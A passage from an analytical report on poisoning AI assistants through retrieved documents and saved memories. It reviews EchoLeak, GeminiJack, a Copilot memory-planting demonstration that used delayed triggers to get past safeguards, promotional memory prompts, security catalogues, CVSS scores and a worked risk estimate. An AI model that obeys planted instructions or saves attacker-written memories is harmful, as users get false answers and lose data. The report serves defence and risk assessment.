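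Ravia assumes a vector database "for simplicity" and adds that Copilot may not use one. Microsoft's description of the semantic index leaves this unclear. In the main text, Microsoft promises to index each user's email later, but a table in the same document lists mailboxes as already supported.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call the attack the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The flaw was in a deployed product, but their timeline includes no attack by an outsider. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both went public on 11 June. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and that customers did not need to do anything. Ravia knew of no setting that customers could have used to prevent the attack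 before the fix.

GeminiJack followed the same pattern in Google's Gemini Enterprise. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker could share a document about budgets without triggering a notification. When any employee later searched for budgets, Gemini Enterprise would retrieve the document and carry out the command in it. The security company Noma reported the flaw in June 2025, and Google had resolved it by November, according to SC Media. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that Google changed how the product works with its retrieval and indexing systems and separated it from a related search service.

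### What "fixed" means for a poisoned answer

Four of the five attacks steal data, which requires a way to send it out, such as a link or an image. A vendor can stop the theft by blocking that route while leaving the planted text in the search results. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a security researcher's account of later attacks on Copilot, argues that this route is the only point where vendors can realistically enforce controls, and that most fixes focus on it for that reason.

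A report that a product was "patched" therefore doesn't establish that false documents no longer affect its answers. Google has not published the details of its fix, so it is unclear whether Gemini Enterprise now retrieves fewer untrusted documents or handles them more safely. The theft demonstrations did not test plain false statements. ConfusedPilot tested them in one example, and Copilot partly resisted them, but not because of a patch.

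### Memory that outlasts the document

Many assistants save facts about a user and add them to later conversations. Someone who can plant an instruction as a false memory doesn't need their document to rank highly in every search. The instruction also remains after the user closes or deletes the document it came from.

Embrace The Red planted a memory in Copilot using a biography of Albert Einstein with instructions buried in the middle. When the user uploaded the file and asked for a summary, Copilot produced a normal one that ended by asking whether the information had been helpful. Whichever way the user answered, Copilot saved a memory written by the researcher. The researcher calls this delay a way around safeguards, some of which check whether the user has just asked for something. From then on, whenever the user typed a password or code into a new conversation, Copilot displayed a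 page that sent it to the researcher's server.

Microsoft reported the memory flaw as fixed in December 2025, and the main route for sending data out as fixed in March 2026. The researcher could also make Copilot delete memories, which would let an attacker remove useful ones or cover their tracks. Copilot showed a small "Memory updated" note when it saved something, but memory was on by default. As of April 2026, according to Microsoft's documentation, changes to memory still left no entries in audit logs, so an investigator who suspected tampering would have had to read through the saved memories.

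This case has little to do with vector databases. Nothing in the demonstration indicates that Copilot finds memories by comparing embeddings, and each memory affects only one user, whereas a poisoned entry in a shared store can reach everyone who queries it. But the case does show why removing a poisoned entry from the store may not be enough once an assistant has copied its content into memory.

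### Businesses that write themselves into memory

Outsiders, mostly companies rather than criminals, have tried something similar. In February 2026, Microsoft reported on links that it had found in 60 days of email traffic. The links, usually behind a button offering to summarise a page, opened an AI assistant with a pre-written prompt. The prompt contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company behind the link as a trusted source or to favour it in future conversations. Microsoft counted 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and, in one case, computer security.

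All 31 were real businesses. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools. The makers of one advertise it as a way to "build presence in AI memory". To adopt the practice, a website owner only needs to install a plugin.

This is grade 3 evidence of attempted memory poisoning, but not of an attack on a document store, because the text never passes through an ingestion path or a search. The assistant receives it as a request from its user, who clicked the button without reading what it would send.

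Microsoft did not establish what the attempts achieved. It gives no figures for how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the memory or how many later recommendations changed. It says effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported in Copilot. The report's most striking story, about a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier on a poisoned recommendation, is invented, as are its scenarios about investments and child safety.

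The count of 50 refers to different wordings, so it doesn't measure how common the practice is either. One wording may have gone to a single person or to a million. Microsoft probably missed many companies, because it looked at links in email and the buttons are mostly on web pages. The findings indicate that dozens of businesses thought the method was worth trying, but they don't show that it worked.

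### Web pages that address the machine

Google looked for similar attempts on the open web and published its results in April 2026. It searched Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion pages a month, for phrases typical of injected commands. Most of the matches were harmless articles about prompt injection. Google therefore used its Gemini model to assess whether each suspicious passage fitted the rest of the page, and people checked what remained.

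Many of the genuine attempts were pranks, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone. Some site owners wanted better summaries of their pages, some wanted to keep AI agents away, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business over competitors. A small number of the attempts were meant to steal data or delete the reader's files. Google judged these unsophisticated and did not find attackers making significant use of the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

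Google also reports that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This is hard to interpret without the underlying counts, since a rise from 25 pages to 33 would also be 32%. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tooling. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

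Google measured how often such text occurs but did not test whether any assistant followed it. The archive also leaves out most social media and all pages behind a login. Google predicts that attacks will soon grow in scale and sophistication, based on the trend and on falling costs.

A bigger gap is that Google's method searches for commands, which are the easiest part of the problem to detect. It misses pages that state a falsehood in ordinary prose or praise a product without addressing the AI system. In the product-recommendation experiment, text of that kind worked better than a plain command.

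### The search for confirmed harm

A grade 4 case requires an investigation to have found that somebody maliciously poisoned an organisation's private document store and that the resulting false answers caused damage. None of the research reports, vendor statements and incident entries discussed here describes such a case, and the Qdrant Cloud breach is not known to be one. These sources are a small part of what incident databases and news archives hold, so a confirmed case may exist elsewhere.

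Incident databases can also suggest that harm has occurred when it hasn't. The OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), an entry in a monitor that collects news reports about AI, classes GeminiJack as an incident that harmed corporate data, but the underlying articles describe a demonstration by researchers. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* treats the attempts that Microsoft observed as actual harm. It also refers to more than 50 companies, apparently by confusing the 50 requests with the 31 businesses behind them. The entry labels this text as AI-generated, and the OECD states that such entries don't represent its official views. A count based on the entries' labels would include two cases of harm that the sources don't support.

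A lack of public cases is compatible with a moderate number of secret ones. Suppose that $N$ attacks have succeeded, that a victim notices and correctly explains each one with probability $d$, and that a victim who has done so makes it public with probability $r$. If the attacks are independent, then

$$P(\text{no public case}) = (1-dr)^N$$

If $d = 0.05$ and $r = 0.5$, values chosen only for illustration, 27 successful attacks would still have an even chance of producing no public case. That chance would fall to 8% with 100 attacks and about one in 2,000 with 300. A thorough search that found nothing would therefore be good evidence against thousands of successful attacks but weak evidence against a few dozen.

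Four explanations for the silence seem possible, and they can all be true at once.

*Attackers have easier routes.* This probably explains most of the lack of reported attacks by criminals. An attacker who can email an employee can send an ordinary phishing message, which doesn't depend on what the employee later asks an assistant. EchoLeak worked only if several safeguards failed in a row, and Microsoft could stop it for every customer with one change. According to Google, attackers used to regard indirect prompt injection as exotic and difficult, and the AI systems they hijacked often failed to carry out the malicious action. Google expects this to change as assistants become more capable and attackers automate their work.

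The argument is different for an employee, who already has access. A saleswoman who wants to mislead the director can falsify the figures before they reach the manager's report. That would deceive everyone who reads the report, not only people who ask Copilot, and it would avoid leaving a second document with her name on it.

Attacks may be rare, and the availability of easier methods would be enough to explain why. But the promotional attempts show that some people will use a method as soon as it takes little effort and seems to carry little risk. Past rarity is therefore a poor guide to the risk for an organisation that opens its vector store to customers or suppliers.

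The explanation that nobody notices is strongest for false statements, which look like the assistant's own mistakes. The demonstrations also removed some clues that might have pointed to an attack. Slack AI left the attacker's message out of its citations, the added sentences in ConfusedPilot suppressed the source, and Copilot's memory left no audit trail.

Vendors' assurances depend on the same kind of records. A week after the first report, Slack said it had no evidence of unauthorised access. The EchoLeak attack sent stolen data through one of Microsoft's own services, so Microsoft may have had a better basis for saying that nobody had used the flaw. Neither statement covers an employee who plants a false document.

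*Companies keep attacks quiet.* Theft of personal data often creates a legal duty to report, but a wrong answer from an internal assistant usually doesn't. A company that found a false page in its wiki might discipline the author and tell nobody outside. This probably explains less than the previous explanation does, because a company can keep quiet only about an attack it has recognised.

### From the open web to a private store

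The attempts by businesses are weak evidence about private stores because the two kinds of attack differ in difficulty and potential gain. Anyone can publish a web page under any name, and one page may reach the users of several assistants. The publisher can then ask those assistants about the product and adjust the text until the answer improves. A private store has fewer readers, and an outsider needs a way into it and usually can't see the result. The number of injected commands on the web therefore can't be used to estimate how often a firm's contracts folder is attacked.

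The motive carries over to companies' private document stores. Apart from pranksters, the most frequent attacker in these reports is a legitimate business that wants a favourable recommendation. It spends almost nothing on the attempt and may regard it as marketing. A supplier whose brochures go into a customer's purchasing assistant has the same reason to influence the answers as a website owner, and it can add documents legitimately. Organisations that index material from suppliers, applicants or customers may be more likely to face slanted documents than a stolen database key.

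## Standards, severity scores and surveys: how organisations rate the risk

Several security catalogues list retrieval poisoning, which could affect, for example, a company that indexes its suppliers' brochures. They show that the attack is possible and describe how to prevent it, but contain no estimate of how often it happens. Readers can easily mistake a place in a top-ten list or a severity score of 10 for such an estimate.

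### OWASP's entry on vectors and embeddings

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes ranked lists of software risks that many security teams use as checklists. OWASP added an entry on vector databases to the 2025 edition of its Top 10 for applications built on language models. According to the edition's introduction, as quoted by the security vendor IronCore Labs, the entry responds to community requests for guidance on securing RAG. Those requests are a good reason to add an entry, but they don't measure how often attacks happen.

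OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* covers five risks: poisoning, unauthorised access to stored data, leaks between groups that share a database, reconstruction of texts from their embeddings, and unwanted changes in the model's behaviour. OWASP's example of the last is an assistant that becomes less sympathetic towards someone with student debt, which few people would call a security problem. The entry's rank therefore applies to all five risks together, not to poisoning alone.

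The OWASP entry cites three references for poisoning. Two concern ConfusedPilot, the demonstration with the false sales report, and the third is a demonstration on Meta's Llama 3 model. The entry contains no figures on how often poisoning occurs.

In OWASP's worked example, a job applicant adds white text on a white background to a résumé, telling the model to recommend the candidate. The screening system follows this instruction when somebody later asks about the applicant's qualifications. OWASP recommends using text extraction that detects hidden content and validating every document before it enters the store. These measures should catch the white text, but they won't catch an invented degree listed in visible text.

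OWASP's general advice starts with access control, with permissions on individual entries and strict separation between groups of users. It then recommends accepting data only from trusted and verified sources, which is sensible for a store of internal policies but impossible for one used to screen people the organisation doesn't know. OWASP also recommends tamper-proof retrieval logs, which deserve more attention than they get. If an operator finds a poisoned document, those logs are the only practical way to work out which users received it.

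The entry dropped from eighth place to ninth in the 2026 edition. Its scope did not change, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the new list.

### How the 2026 ranking works

Until 2026, OWASP ranked its entries by expert judgement alone. For the new edition, as ReversingLabs, another security company, reports, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Automated classifiers found enough detail in 6,639 of them, or 86%, to sort them by type of risk. The community vote makes up three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data one-quarter. If $v$ is an entry's standing in the vote and $d$ its standing in the data, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the weighting amounts to

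$$\text{score} = 0.75\,v + 0.25\,d$$

This example assumes a common scale for the vote and the data. An entry that practitioners fear ($v = 0.9$) but that hardly appears in the records ($d = 0.1$) scores 0.70. An entry that they fear less ($v = 0.5$) but that appears often in the records ($d = 0.9$) scores 0.60. With equal weights, the first would score 0.50 and the second 0.70, reversing their order. The project leaders defend giving the vote more weight by arguing that one noisy year of data shouldn't override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

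The choice mattered because prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, is that teams work so hard to stop prompt injection that few successful attacks reach a public database. This may be right, but the count would also be low if attacks were rarely attempted or went unnoticed. Other evidence is therefore needed before the low count can be treated as a sign of high risk.

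Many of the 7,714 "incidents" may not describe attacks, because a vulnerability database records discovered flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them.

Retrieval poisoning has a further problem, because the same event could end up under several headings:

| How a reporter might describe one poisoned document | Likely OWASP entry |
|---|---|
| A command hidden in a stored file changed the answer | Prompt injection (1st in 2026) |
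| Someone manipulated the embedding data | Data and model poisoning (5th) |
| The assistant gave a confident wrong answer | Misinformation (7th) |
| The retrieval store took in a malicious document | Vector and embedding weaknesses (9th) |
| An agent carried false content into later sessions | Memory and context poisoning (on a separate list for agents) |

Invicti reports that misinformation ranked near the bottom of the practitioner vote but near the top in the records, the widest gap on the list. A successful poisoning would probably be filed as misinformation, if it were filed at all, because the person who reports a wrong answer has seen the answer but usually not the document store. A low count under "vector and embedding weaknesses" would therefore be poor evidence of safety. Poisoning isn't necessarily a large share of misinformation reports, since models produce plenty of false answers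 without an attacker's help.

The vector entry fell from eighth to ninth place because misinformation and unbounded consumption (attacks that run up computing costs) overtook it, while improper output handling fell behind it. Poisoning is not needed to explain the change. ReversingLabs quotes the engineer Advait Patel as saying that such a fall is only relative, and presents this as a comment on embeddings. Patel was talking about output handling, but the same reasoning applies to embeddings.

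### The vote as a survey

OWASP's vote is in effect an opinion survey of people who work on AI security, and it is open to the same questions as any other survey.

The sample consists of hundreds of practitioners who chose to take part. The 30,000 members cited in OWASP (2026), the project's announcement, are its LinkedIn followers, not voters. The project's sponsors include companies that sell AI security products, such as WitnessAI and F5. They didn't necessarily influence the ranking, but people who defend AI systems for a living are likely to be overrepresented among the contributors compared with people who run a small company's chatbot.

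Practitioners voted, in effect, on which risks matter most. Someone who has never seen a poisoned store can still rank poisoning highly, and may well be right to. Patel fairly distinguishes the vote, which measures what practitioners worry about, from the incident data, which measures what has caused harm.

Estimating how often poisoning happens would require a different survey, one that asks operators whether they found an unauthorised or deliberately false entry in the past year and how they looked for one. The first question is nearly useless without the second, because a company that has never checked its store can truthfully say it has found nothing.

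### ASI06: poisoned memory and context

In December 2025, OWASP published a separate list for AI agents, which use tools and act over several steps. Its sixth entry, ASI06, is "Memory and Context Poisoning". The *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, paraphrases it as covering RAG stores as well as memory and context windows. Vectorize's *OWASP ASI06* describes three routes in: malicious entries from an untrusted ingestion path, shared session context that spreads an injection from one user to another, and crafted content that the agent summarises into memory.

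The vector entry handles the last route least well. The agent itself reads something, condenses it and saves the result to the store, so the database log shows a write by a trusted program.

According to Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), hundreds of people contributed to the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, and its review board included people from NIST (the US standards institute), Microsoft, Amazon and the Alan Turing Institute. The list supports its entries with examples, such as an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini for ASI06, but gives no counts. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that these risks are "not theoretical" and that early adopters have experienced them. Their example for another entry is EchoLeak, which researchers demonstrated but which, according to Microsoft, nobody exploited. It shows that the risk is more than theoretical, but hardly shows that adopters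 have experienced it.

OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), written by the co-lead of ASI06, gives a fuller example. Researchers at Cisco found a flaw in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which they named MemoryTrap. A developer copies a software project from the internet, the agent detects that some components are missing, and the developer approves their installation. Malicious content in the project then reaches the agent's permanent memory and global settings, where it affects other projects and survives a restart. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt, the instructions to which the model gives the highest priority. This closed one route by which stored text could gain that priority, but did not make stored text in general more reliable. No vector database was involved, so the case supports the broad claim about memory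 better than the narrower one about retrieval.

Vectorize, which sells a product in this area, says that attacks of this kind succeed in 80% to over 99% of cases "across academic studies". These are laboratory rates, and they depend on the same conditions that made the rates in basic pipelines so high. The company also gives buyers a checklist of 22 features and says a product with 15 or more is credible, but it offers no evidence for that threshold. Several of the features concern leaked passwords, and none of the 22 would detect a false statement written in plain prose from a trusted account.

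### MITRE ATLAS: a map of methods

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue breaks attacks into techniques but doesn't rank their risk. In its July 2026 data, several techniques can serve as stages of one poisoning attack. An attacker can begin with "Gather RAG-Indexed Targets", finding out what an assistant reads from its public documentation or by asking it. "Retrieval Content Crafting" is writing something that users' questions will bring up, and "RAG Poisoning" is getting it indexed. A related technique covers text planted through public-facing systems such as email and service desks, including text inside images, screenshots and invoices that the organisation's software converts for indexing.

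According to the description of fake database entries, a fake document inside a genuine record gets past monitoring tools. The database has no separate entry for the fake document, so someone has to edit or delete the record that contains it.

MITRE rates the other two named techniques, fake entries and the poisoning of an agent's memory, as "Demonstrated", the same as RAG poisoning. Cunningham and Dotter recommend the maturity filter for prioritising "emerging versus mature threats". It can help with that, as long as readers don't take a low rating to mean that a technique is rare. In the same data, searching academic journals and reading technical blogs to prepare for an attack are rated only "Feasible", the lowest level. Attackers certainly read blogs, but nobody publishes incident reports about it, and the rating reflects what MITRE has documented.

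MITRE's rating for memory poisoning is harder to reconcile with the evidence. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that 31 companies had used promotional prompts to try to write themselves into assistants' memories. MITRE last revised its memory entry in May and left the rating at "Demonstrated". It may not regard a company promoting itself as the "threat actor" that its top level requires, or it may want evidence that the attempts worked. Retellings have also made Microsoft's finding sound worse. Roval AI's *Agent memory poisoning* describes 50 attempts "at 31 companies", which presents the companies behind the prompts as the victims.

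MITRE offers less on defence so far. Its companion catalogue of countermeasures, D3FEND, repeats the definition of RAG poisoning but has not yet linked it to any of the files, records or other objects that D3FEND uses to match attacks to defences.

NIST's guidance is relevant mainly to companies that have to document how they manage risk. Invicti reports that an appendix to the 2026 OWASP list maps each of the ten entries to nine outside frameworks, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and NIST AI 600-1, its profile for generative AI. A company that already reports against NIST's framework can use the appendix to find where to document the risk of a poisoned vector store, but the number of frameworks that list an attack doesn't show how common it is.

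### What a score of 10.0 measures

Security teams usually use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, to help decide what to fix first. ChromaToast (CVE-2026-45829), the flaw that lets strangers run code on some Chroma servers, has a score of 10.0.

The CVSS 4.0 base score depends on eleven ratings, and the public CVE record for ChromaToast gives the worst value for each. The table groups these ratings and also applies them to an employee who puts a false page on the company wiki.

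| What CVSS rates | ChromaToast | A false wiki page |
|---|---|---|
| How the attacker reaches the target | Over the network | Through the wiki's normal editing function |
| Special conditions | None | The page has to rank well for what people ask |
| Account needed | None | An ordinary staff account |
| Action by another person | None | Somebody has to ask, and believe the answer |
| Damage to the attacked software | High loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability | None; it stores and returns the page as designed |
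| Damage to other systems | High on the same three counts | Depends on what people do with the answer |

The method fails in the bottom half of the last column because CVSS scores flaws in software, and here there isn't one. The wiki accepted an edit from someone allowed to edit, the search found a relevant page and the model answered from it. So there is no CVE number and no score, and a tool that sorts a company's problems by CVSS will put ChromaToast at the top and never show the wiki page. But for a company that runs Chroma's unaffected Rust server on a private network, the wiki page is the greater risk.

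The 10.0 score also doesn't measure whether anyone's answers will change. An abandoned test server gets the same base score as the database behind a hotel's chatbot, because none of the eleven ratings covers whether an assistant reads the database or how many people use it. Poisoning requires only the ability to change data, but a flaw that gave outsiders only that ability would score lower.

OSV's *CVE-2026-45833* (2026) gives a related Chroma flaw a score of 9.4. The flaw's eleven ratings are identical to ChromaToast's except that the attacker needs a login with permission to update a collection. Whether anyone on the internet can attack a system, or only someone with an account, may be the most important fact for estimating its risk of poisoning. Here, that difference lowers the CVSS score by only 0.6 points, and both flaws are rated "critical".

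CVSS was built to rate severity, not likelihood. Operators can adjust a base score for their own circumstances, and separate forecasts estimate the chance that somebody will exploit a given flaw. But those forecasts apply to the software and don't cover what a chatbot will tell a customer.

The 10.0 score for ChromaToast has circulated widely, but it seems to come from one assessment that other sites repeated, so the repetition adds less support than it seems to. HiddenLayer, whose researcher found the flaw, also issued the CVE record. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the same score. NVD's *CVE-2026-45829 Detail*, the page in NIST's vulnerability database, had no assessment by NIST when it was archived in June. Red Hat warns on its page for the flaw that its scores can differ from other vendors' because they depend on how each vendor builds the software. The original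 assessment is probably right about code execution.

### How vendors decide what counts as a vulnerability

When researchers report a poisoned answer, the vendor has to decide whether its product violated a security guarantee or worked as designed on bad data. The same question makes these attacks difficult to score with CVSS. The cases already described suggest how vendors tend to decide.

Slack, Microsoft and Google patched the flaws that let attacks extract private data, and Anthropic closed the route that MemoryTrap used. In each case, information or authority crossed a boundary that customers rely on. ConfusedPilot's false sales report crossed no such boundary, because it was added by an employee who had permission to add files. The researchers' website mentions no patch for it.

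Judging by these few cases, a vendor is likely to accept a report about stolen data but treat a false answer as the customer's problem. A bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, would reject most false-document attacks if it applied the same test. Researchers then have a reason to turn a poisoning attack into a data theft before reporting it, which may partly explain why four of the five product demonstrations were thefts. The public record of vulnerabilities, and any ranking based on it, would then over-represent data theft too.

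A vendor's agreement isn't always necessary, however. When Chroma didn't respond, HiddenLayer could still issue a CVE record for ChromaToast because ChromaToast is an ordinary software flaw, but it couldn't have issued one for a poisoned document.

### Hostile text or ordinary access control

Security specialists disagree about what an organisation should do first. Some would treat everything the model retrieves as hostile and design the system accordingly. Others would start with ordinary permissions, arguing that most companies haven't got those right yet.

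Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo gives the best technical argument for the hostile-text view in ReversingLabs's report. Conventional databases once had a similar problem, because text typed into a form could run as a command. Programmers solved it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately. Language models have no equivalent, because instructions and documents arrive in the same stream of text, so countermeasures make an attack less likely but cannot rule it out. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, says he once expected sufficient care to largely prevent prompt injection, but now considers it unavoidable. The 2026 list therefore advises designing systems so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model.

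The experiments on defences support this pessimism. TriShieldRAG's entry check, for example, failed as soon as the attackers stopped copying the question. Attackers can study the filter a company relies on to separate good text from bad.

Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which makes login and permission software, agrees with OWASP's premise but draws a more conventional conclusion. Because a model's behaviour is probabilistic while its credentials have fixed limits, Hayes would spend less on hardening the model's inputs and more on short-lived credentials that reach only what the task requires. The same argument applies to write access. An administrator can list who may add documents to a store, halve that list in an afternoon and verify the result, whereas no one can verify a filter that way. Permissions also deal with unguarded databases, leaked keys and tenants who can edit each other's entries,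 none of which can be fixed by screening text.

Larry Maccherone of Lumenize objects to both camps' preference for approving agents in advance. An agent behaves differently on every run, so Maccherone thinks nobody can approve its behaviour beforehand and organisations should invest in noticing failures quickly and correcting them. This idea is attractive for agents that crash or delete files, but it suits poisoning badly because a false answer sets off no alarm and the organisation may never receive feedback about it.

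The two main positions are closer than they sound, because "assume that the model will be fooled" in practice means "limit its permissions". Limiting what a fooled model can reach works against hidden commands, which succeed only if the model does something, such as sending a file, running a script or opening a link. Neither position protects against false statements, which can do harm through the model's answer alone. For example, a hotel's chatbot can give a guest a fraudster's phone number without using any permission it shouldn't have, and the guest then makes the call.

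Write permissions provide most of the protection against false statements when a short list of employees supplies the documents, which is the reason to start with them. They provide little when applicants, customers or suppliers supply the documents, because those people are supposed to have access. An organisation that accepts documents from outsiders has to decide which answers may rely on them at all. For example, it could let its purchasing assistant quote a supplier's brochure on the dimensions of a pump, but require a second source before the assistant compares the pump with a competitor's or gives out the supplier's bank details.

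## A worked risk assessment

No catalogue or severity score can give an organisation its own risk of poisoning, but it can make a rough estimate from facts about its system. It needs to know who can write to the sources, what the software indexes, who reads the answers and what the assistant can do. Here are the answers for three invented deployments:

| | Public support assistant | Internal policy assistant | Open database |
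|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write | Any customer who sends a ticket, and support staff | All 600 employees, through the company wiki | Anyone who finds the server's address |
| What gets indexed | Help pages and a summary of every closed ticket | Every wiki page, soon after each edit | Repair manuals that an engineer uploaded once |
| Who reads the answers | All customers | All employees | 30 service technicians |
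| What the assistant can do | Answer questions and approve refunds of up to €50 | Answer questions | Answer questions |

The support assistant has the most potential attackers and the most readers. The OWASP AI Exchange's *4. Runtime conventional security threats* describes a possible attack on this kind of system. Someone sends a support request containing a made-up return policy. An AI agent saves a summary of the request in a shared vector store, and other agents then quote the policy to customers until somebody removes the entry.

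That example is hypothetical, but auditors have found a similar weakness in real software. Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* (2024) describes the security firm's review of an open-source support chatbot. The chatbot indexed forum threads and comments on software bugs alongside the official documentation, and treated them all as equally authoritative. An attacker who knew the indexing schedule could post a false discussion just before a run and delete it just afterwards. The forum's moderators would then find nothing, but the copy would stay in the vector database because the software never checked whether its sources still existed. Trail of Bits reports no actual attack. It attributes the weakness mainly to the project's role as a sample for other developers to copy. Some of those developers may have reproduced the weakness in their own software.

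The wiki has fewer possible attackers, and each edit shows its author's name. But employees know which questions their colleagues ask, and they can query the assistant to see whether an edit worked.

The open database has the fewest readers and is the easiest to get into. Its owner may have left it without a password just by keeping the default settings. According to Snyk, Qdrant's default Docker image required no authentication in August 2025. An intruder could delete the genuine manuals as well as add false ones, and a technician who gets a wrong pressure setting could be injured. The owner can decide what to do without a formula, because closing the port and setting a password takes minutes, and rebuilding the database from the original manuals removes anything an intruder may have left.

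### The wiki in numbers

For the other two deployments, the decision is less obvious and an estimate can help. The expected number of wrong answers a year is

$$E = p \times q \times s$$

where $p$ is the chance that somebody successfully plants a document in a given year, $q$ is the number of target questions that people ask before its removal, and $s$ is the share of those answers that the document changes.

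Suppose that employees ask the policy assistant 200 times a year how much notice they must give before parental leave. Someone adds a wiki page with a false notice period, and a colleague removes it after 90 days. By then, people have asked the question about 49 times (200 × 90/365). If the chance of such a planting is 5% a year, Korn's success rates for a single planted document give these results:

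| Planted page | System | Share changed | Wrong answers if planted | Expected wrong answers a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrafted false text | Simple pipeline | 32.8% | 16 | 0.8 |
| Crafted text | Simple pipeline | 83.0% | 41 | 2.0 |
| Uncrafted false text | Agent that searches again | 11.4% | 6 | 0.3 |
| Crafted text | Agent that searches again | 45.9% | 23 | 1.1 |

The expected value of 0.8 wrong answers a year is an average over uneven years. In 19 years out of 20 there would be no planting, and in the other year there would be about 16 wrong answers.

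Only one input was measured, and that was on a different system. The next table starts from the first row above and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Where it comes from | Starting value | Range tried | Expected wrong answers a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of planting | Assumed | 5% a year | 1–20% | 0.2–3.2 |
| Target questions | Assumed, but an operator can count them in the query logs | 200 a year | 50–1,000 | 0.2–4.0 |
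| Time to removal | Assumed | 90 days | 7–365 days | 0.06–3.3 |
| Share changed | Measured by Korn | 32.8% | 11.4–83.0% | 0.3–2.0 |

Korn's 95% confidence interval for the 32.8% figure is 29.8% to 35.8%. Using either end of that range would only move the result to 0.7 or 0.9 wrong answers a year, so sampling error matters little compared with the guessed inputs. The formula gives about 0.001 wrong answers a year with every input at its most favourable value, and 166 with every input at its least favourable.

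This result is too uncertain to show whether the company has a serious problem. It is more useful for comparing protective measures, because the formula multiplies its factors and the unknown ones cancel out. Removing false pages after 9 days instead of 90 cuts the expected number by 90%, whether the chance of planting is 1% or 20%.

By the same reasoning, what matters most for the support assistant is how quickly the company notices a false policy. If customers ask about returns 20,000 times a year, again an assumed figure, the assistant gets about 55 such questions a day. At a rate of 32.8%, it would answer about 18 of them wrongly, so a company that took a month to notice would have misinformed more than 500 customers.

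Published risk scores can hide how much of an assessment is guesswork. In *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Ward and Harguess (2025) rate the poisoning of a generic company assistant at 19.88 before security controls and 6.94 after them. Each score is likelihood multiplied by impact: 6.63 × 3 before and 4.63 × 1.5 after. Ward and Harguess based these numbers on their own judgement. They ran no attack and name live testing as future work. The two decimal places add no useful precision, but the scoring does make an assessor state which factor each control is supposed to reduce.

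### How the estimate can mislead

The formula assumes that each of the 49 questions has an independent 32.8% chance of a wrong answer. Korn's rate is an average over 921 different questions, but the employees keep asking much the same one. If the false page outranks the genuine page for that question and leads the model to a wrong answer, it will probably do so nearly every time. The likely result is therefore close to 49 wrong answers or close to none, and 16 is the average over many possible targets.

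An attacker can improve on that average by choosing a question that the wiki barely covers. The false page then ranks higher, less of the retrieved text contradicts it, and fewer colleagues know the subject well enough to notice. The six conditions for harm are therefore not independent, and multiplying their average rates can badly understate the risk from an attacker who knows the company.

The estimate is also too low for an edit to the genuine page. Korn's rates apply to a false document that competes with a correct one. If an employee changes the notice period on the only page that mentions it, the correct version disappears from the store at the next indexing run. The share of changed answers could then approach 100%, giving 49 wrong answers if such an edit happened, or an expected 2.5 a year. However, people who follow the page may get a notification of the edit.

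Attackers also switch routes when one is closed. Suppose the 5% reflects the chance that some employee wants to mislead colleagues, and that this person could use either the wiki or a shared folder that the assistant also reads. Closing the folder would leave the chance at 5%, because the attacker would use the wiki. An operator should estimate the risk across all open routes, and should assume a control greatly reduces that risk only if the remaining routes are harder to use.

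Benchmark rates may be too high or too low for a particular company. Korn kept only questions for which the search normally found a correct passage, roughly a third of the original set, so a company wiki with patchier coverage would be easier to attack. Other differences favour the company. Korn found that the attack tended to succeed on all four systems when the answer was short, typically about 15 characters, and was more likely to fail when the answer was longer and had several parts. It may therefore work better on a question about the length of a notice period than on one about who qualifies for parental leave. Employees also word their questions in many ways, whereas each crafted text in the experiment opened with the exact question.

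Finally, $E$ counts wrong answers without measuring the damage each one does. If correcting each misunderstanding about notice periods takes €30 of HR staff time, 16 wrong answers cost about €500. A single invoice paid to a fraudster's account could cost a hundred times as much. An operator should therefore run the estimate separately for the few questions where a wrong answer could cause serious harm, such as those about payments, medical advice or machine settings, even if people rarely ask them.

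### What each control removes

The table links the main controls to the conditions for a successful attack, in order: write access, indexing, retrieval, reranking, the model's use of the document, and action on the model's output before anyone finds the document.

| Control | Condition that it blocks or weakens | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication on the database | Write access for strangers | Tickets, staff edits and stolen keys |
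| Server-side embedding | Retrieval, because the attacker can't choose the vector | Text that resembles the question |
| Source approval | Write access and indexing | False statements that the approver believes |
| Separation of tenants | Write access and retrieval across groups | Poisoning within a group |
| Provenance records | Action before discovery, by speeding up the investigation | Everything until someone suspects a problem |
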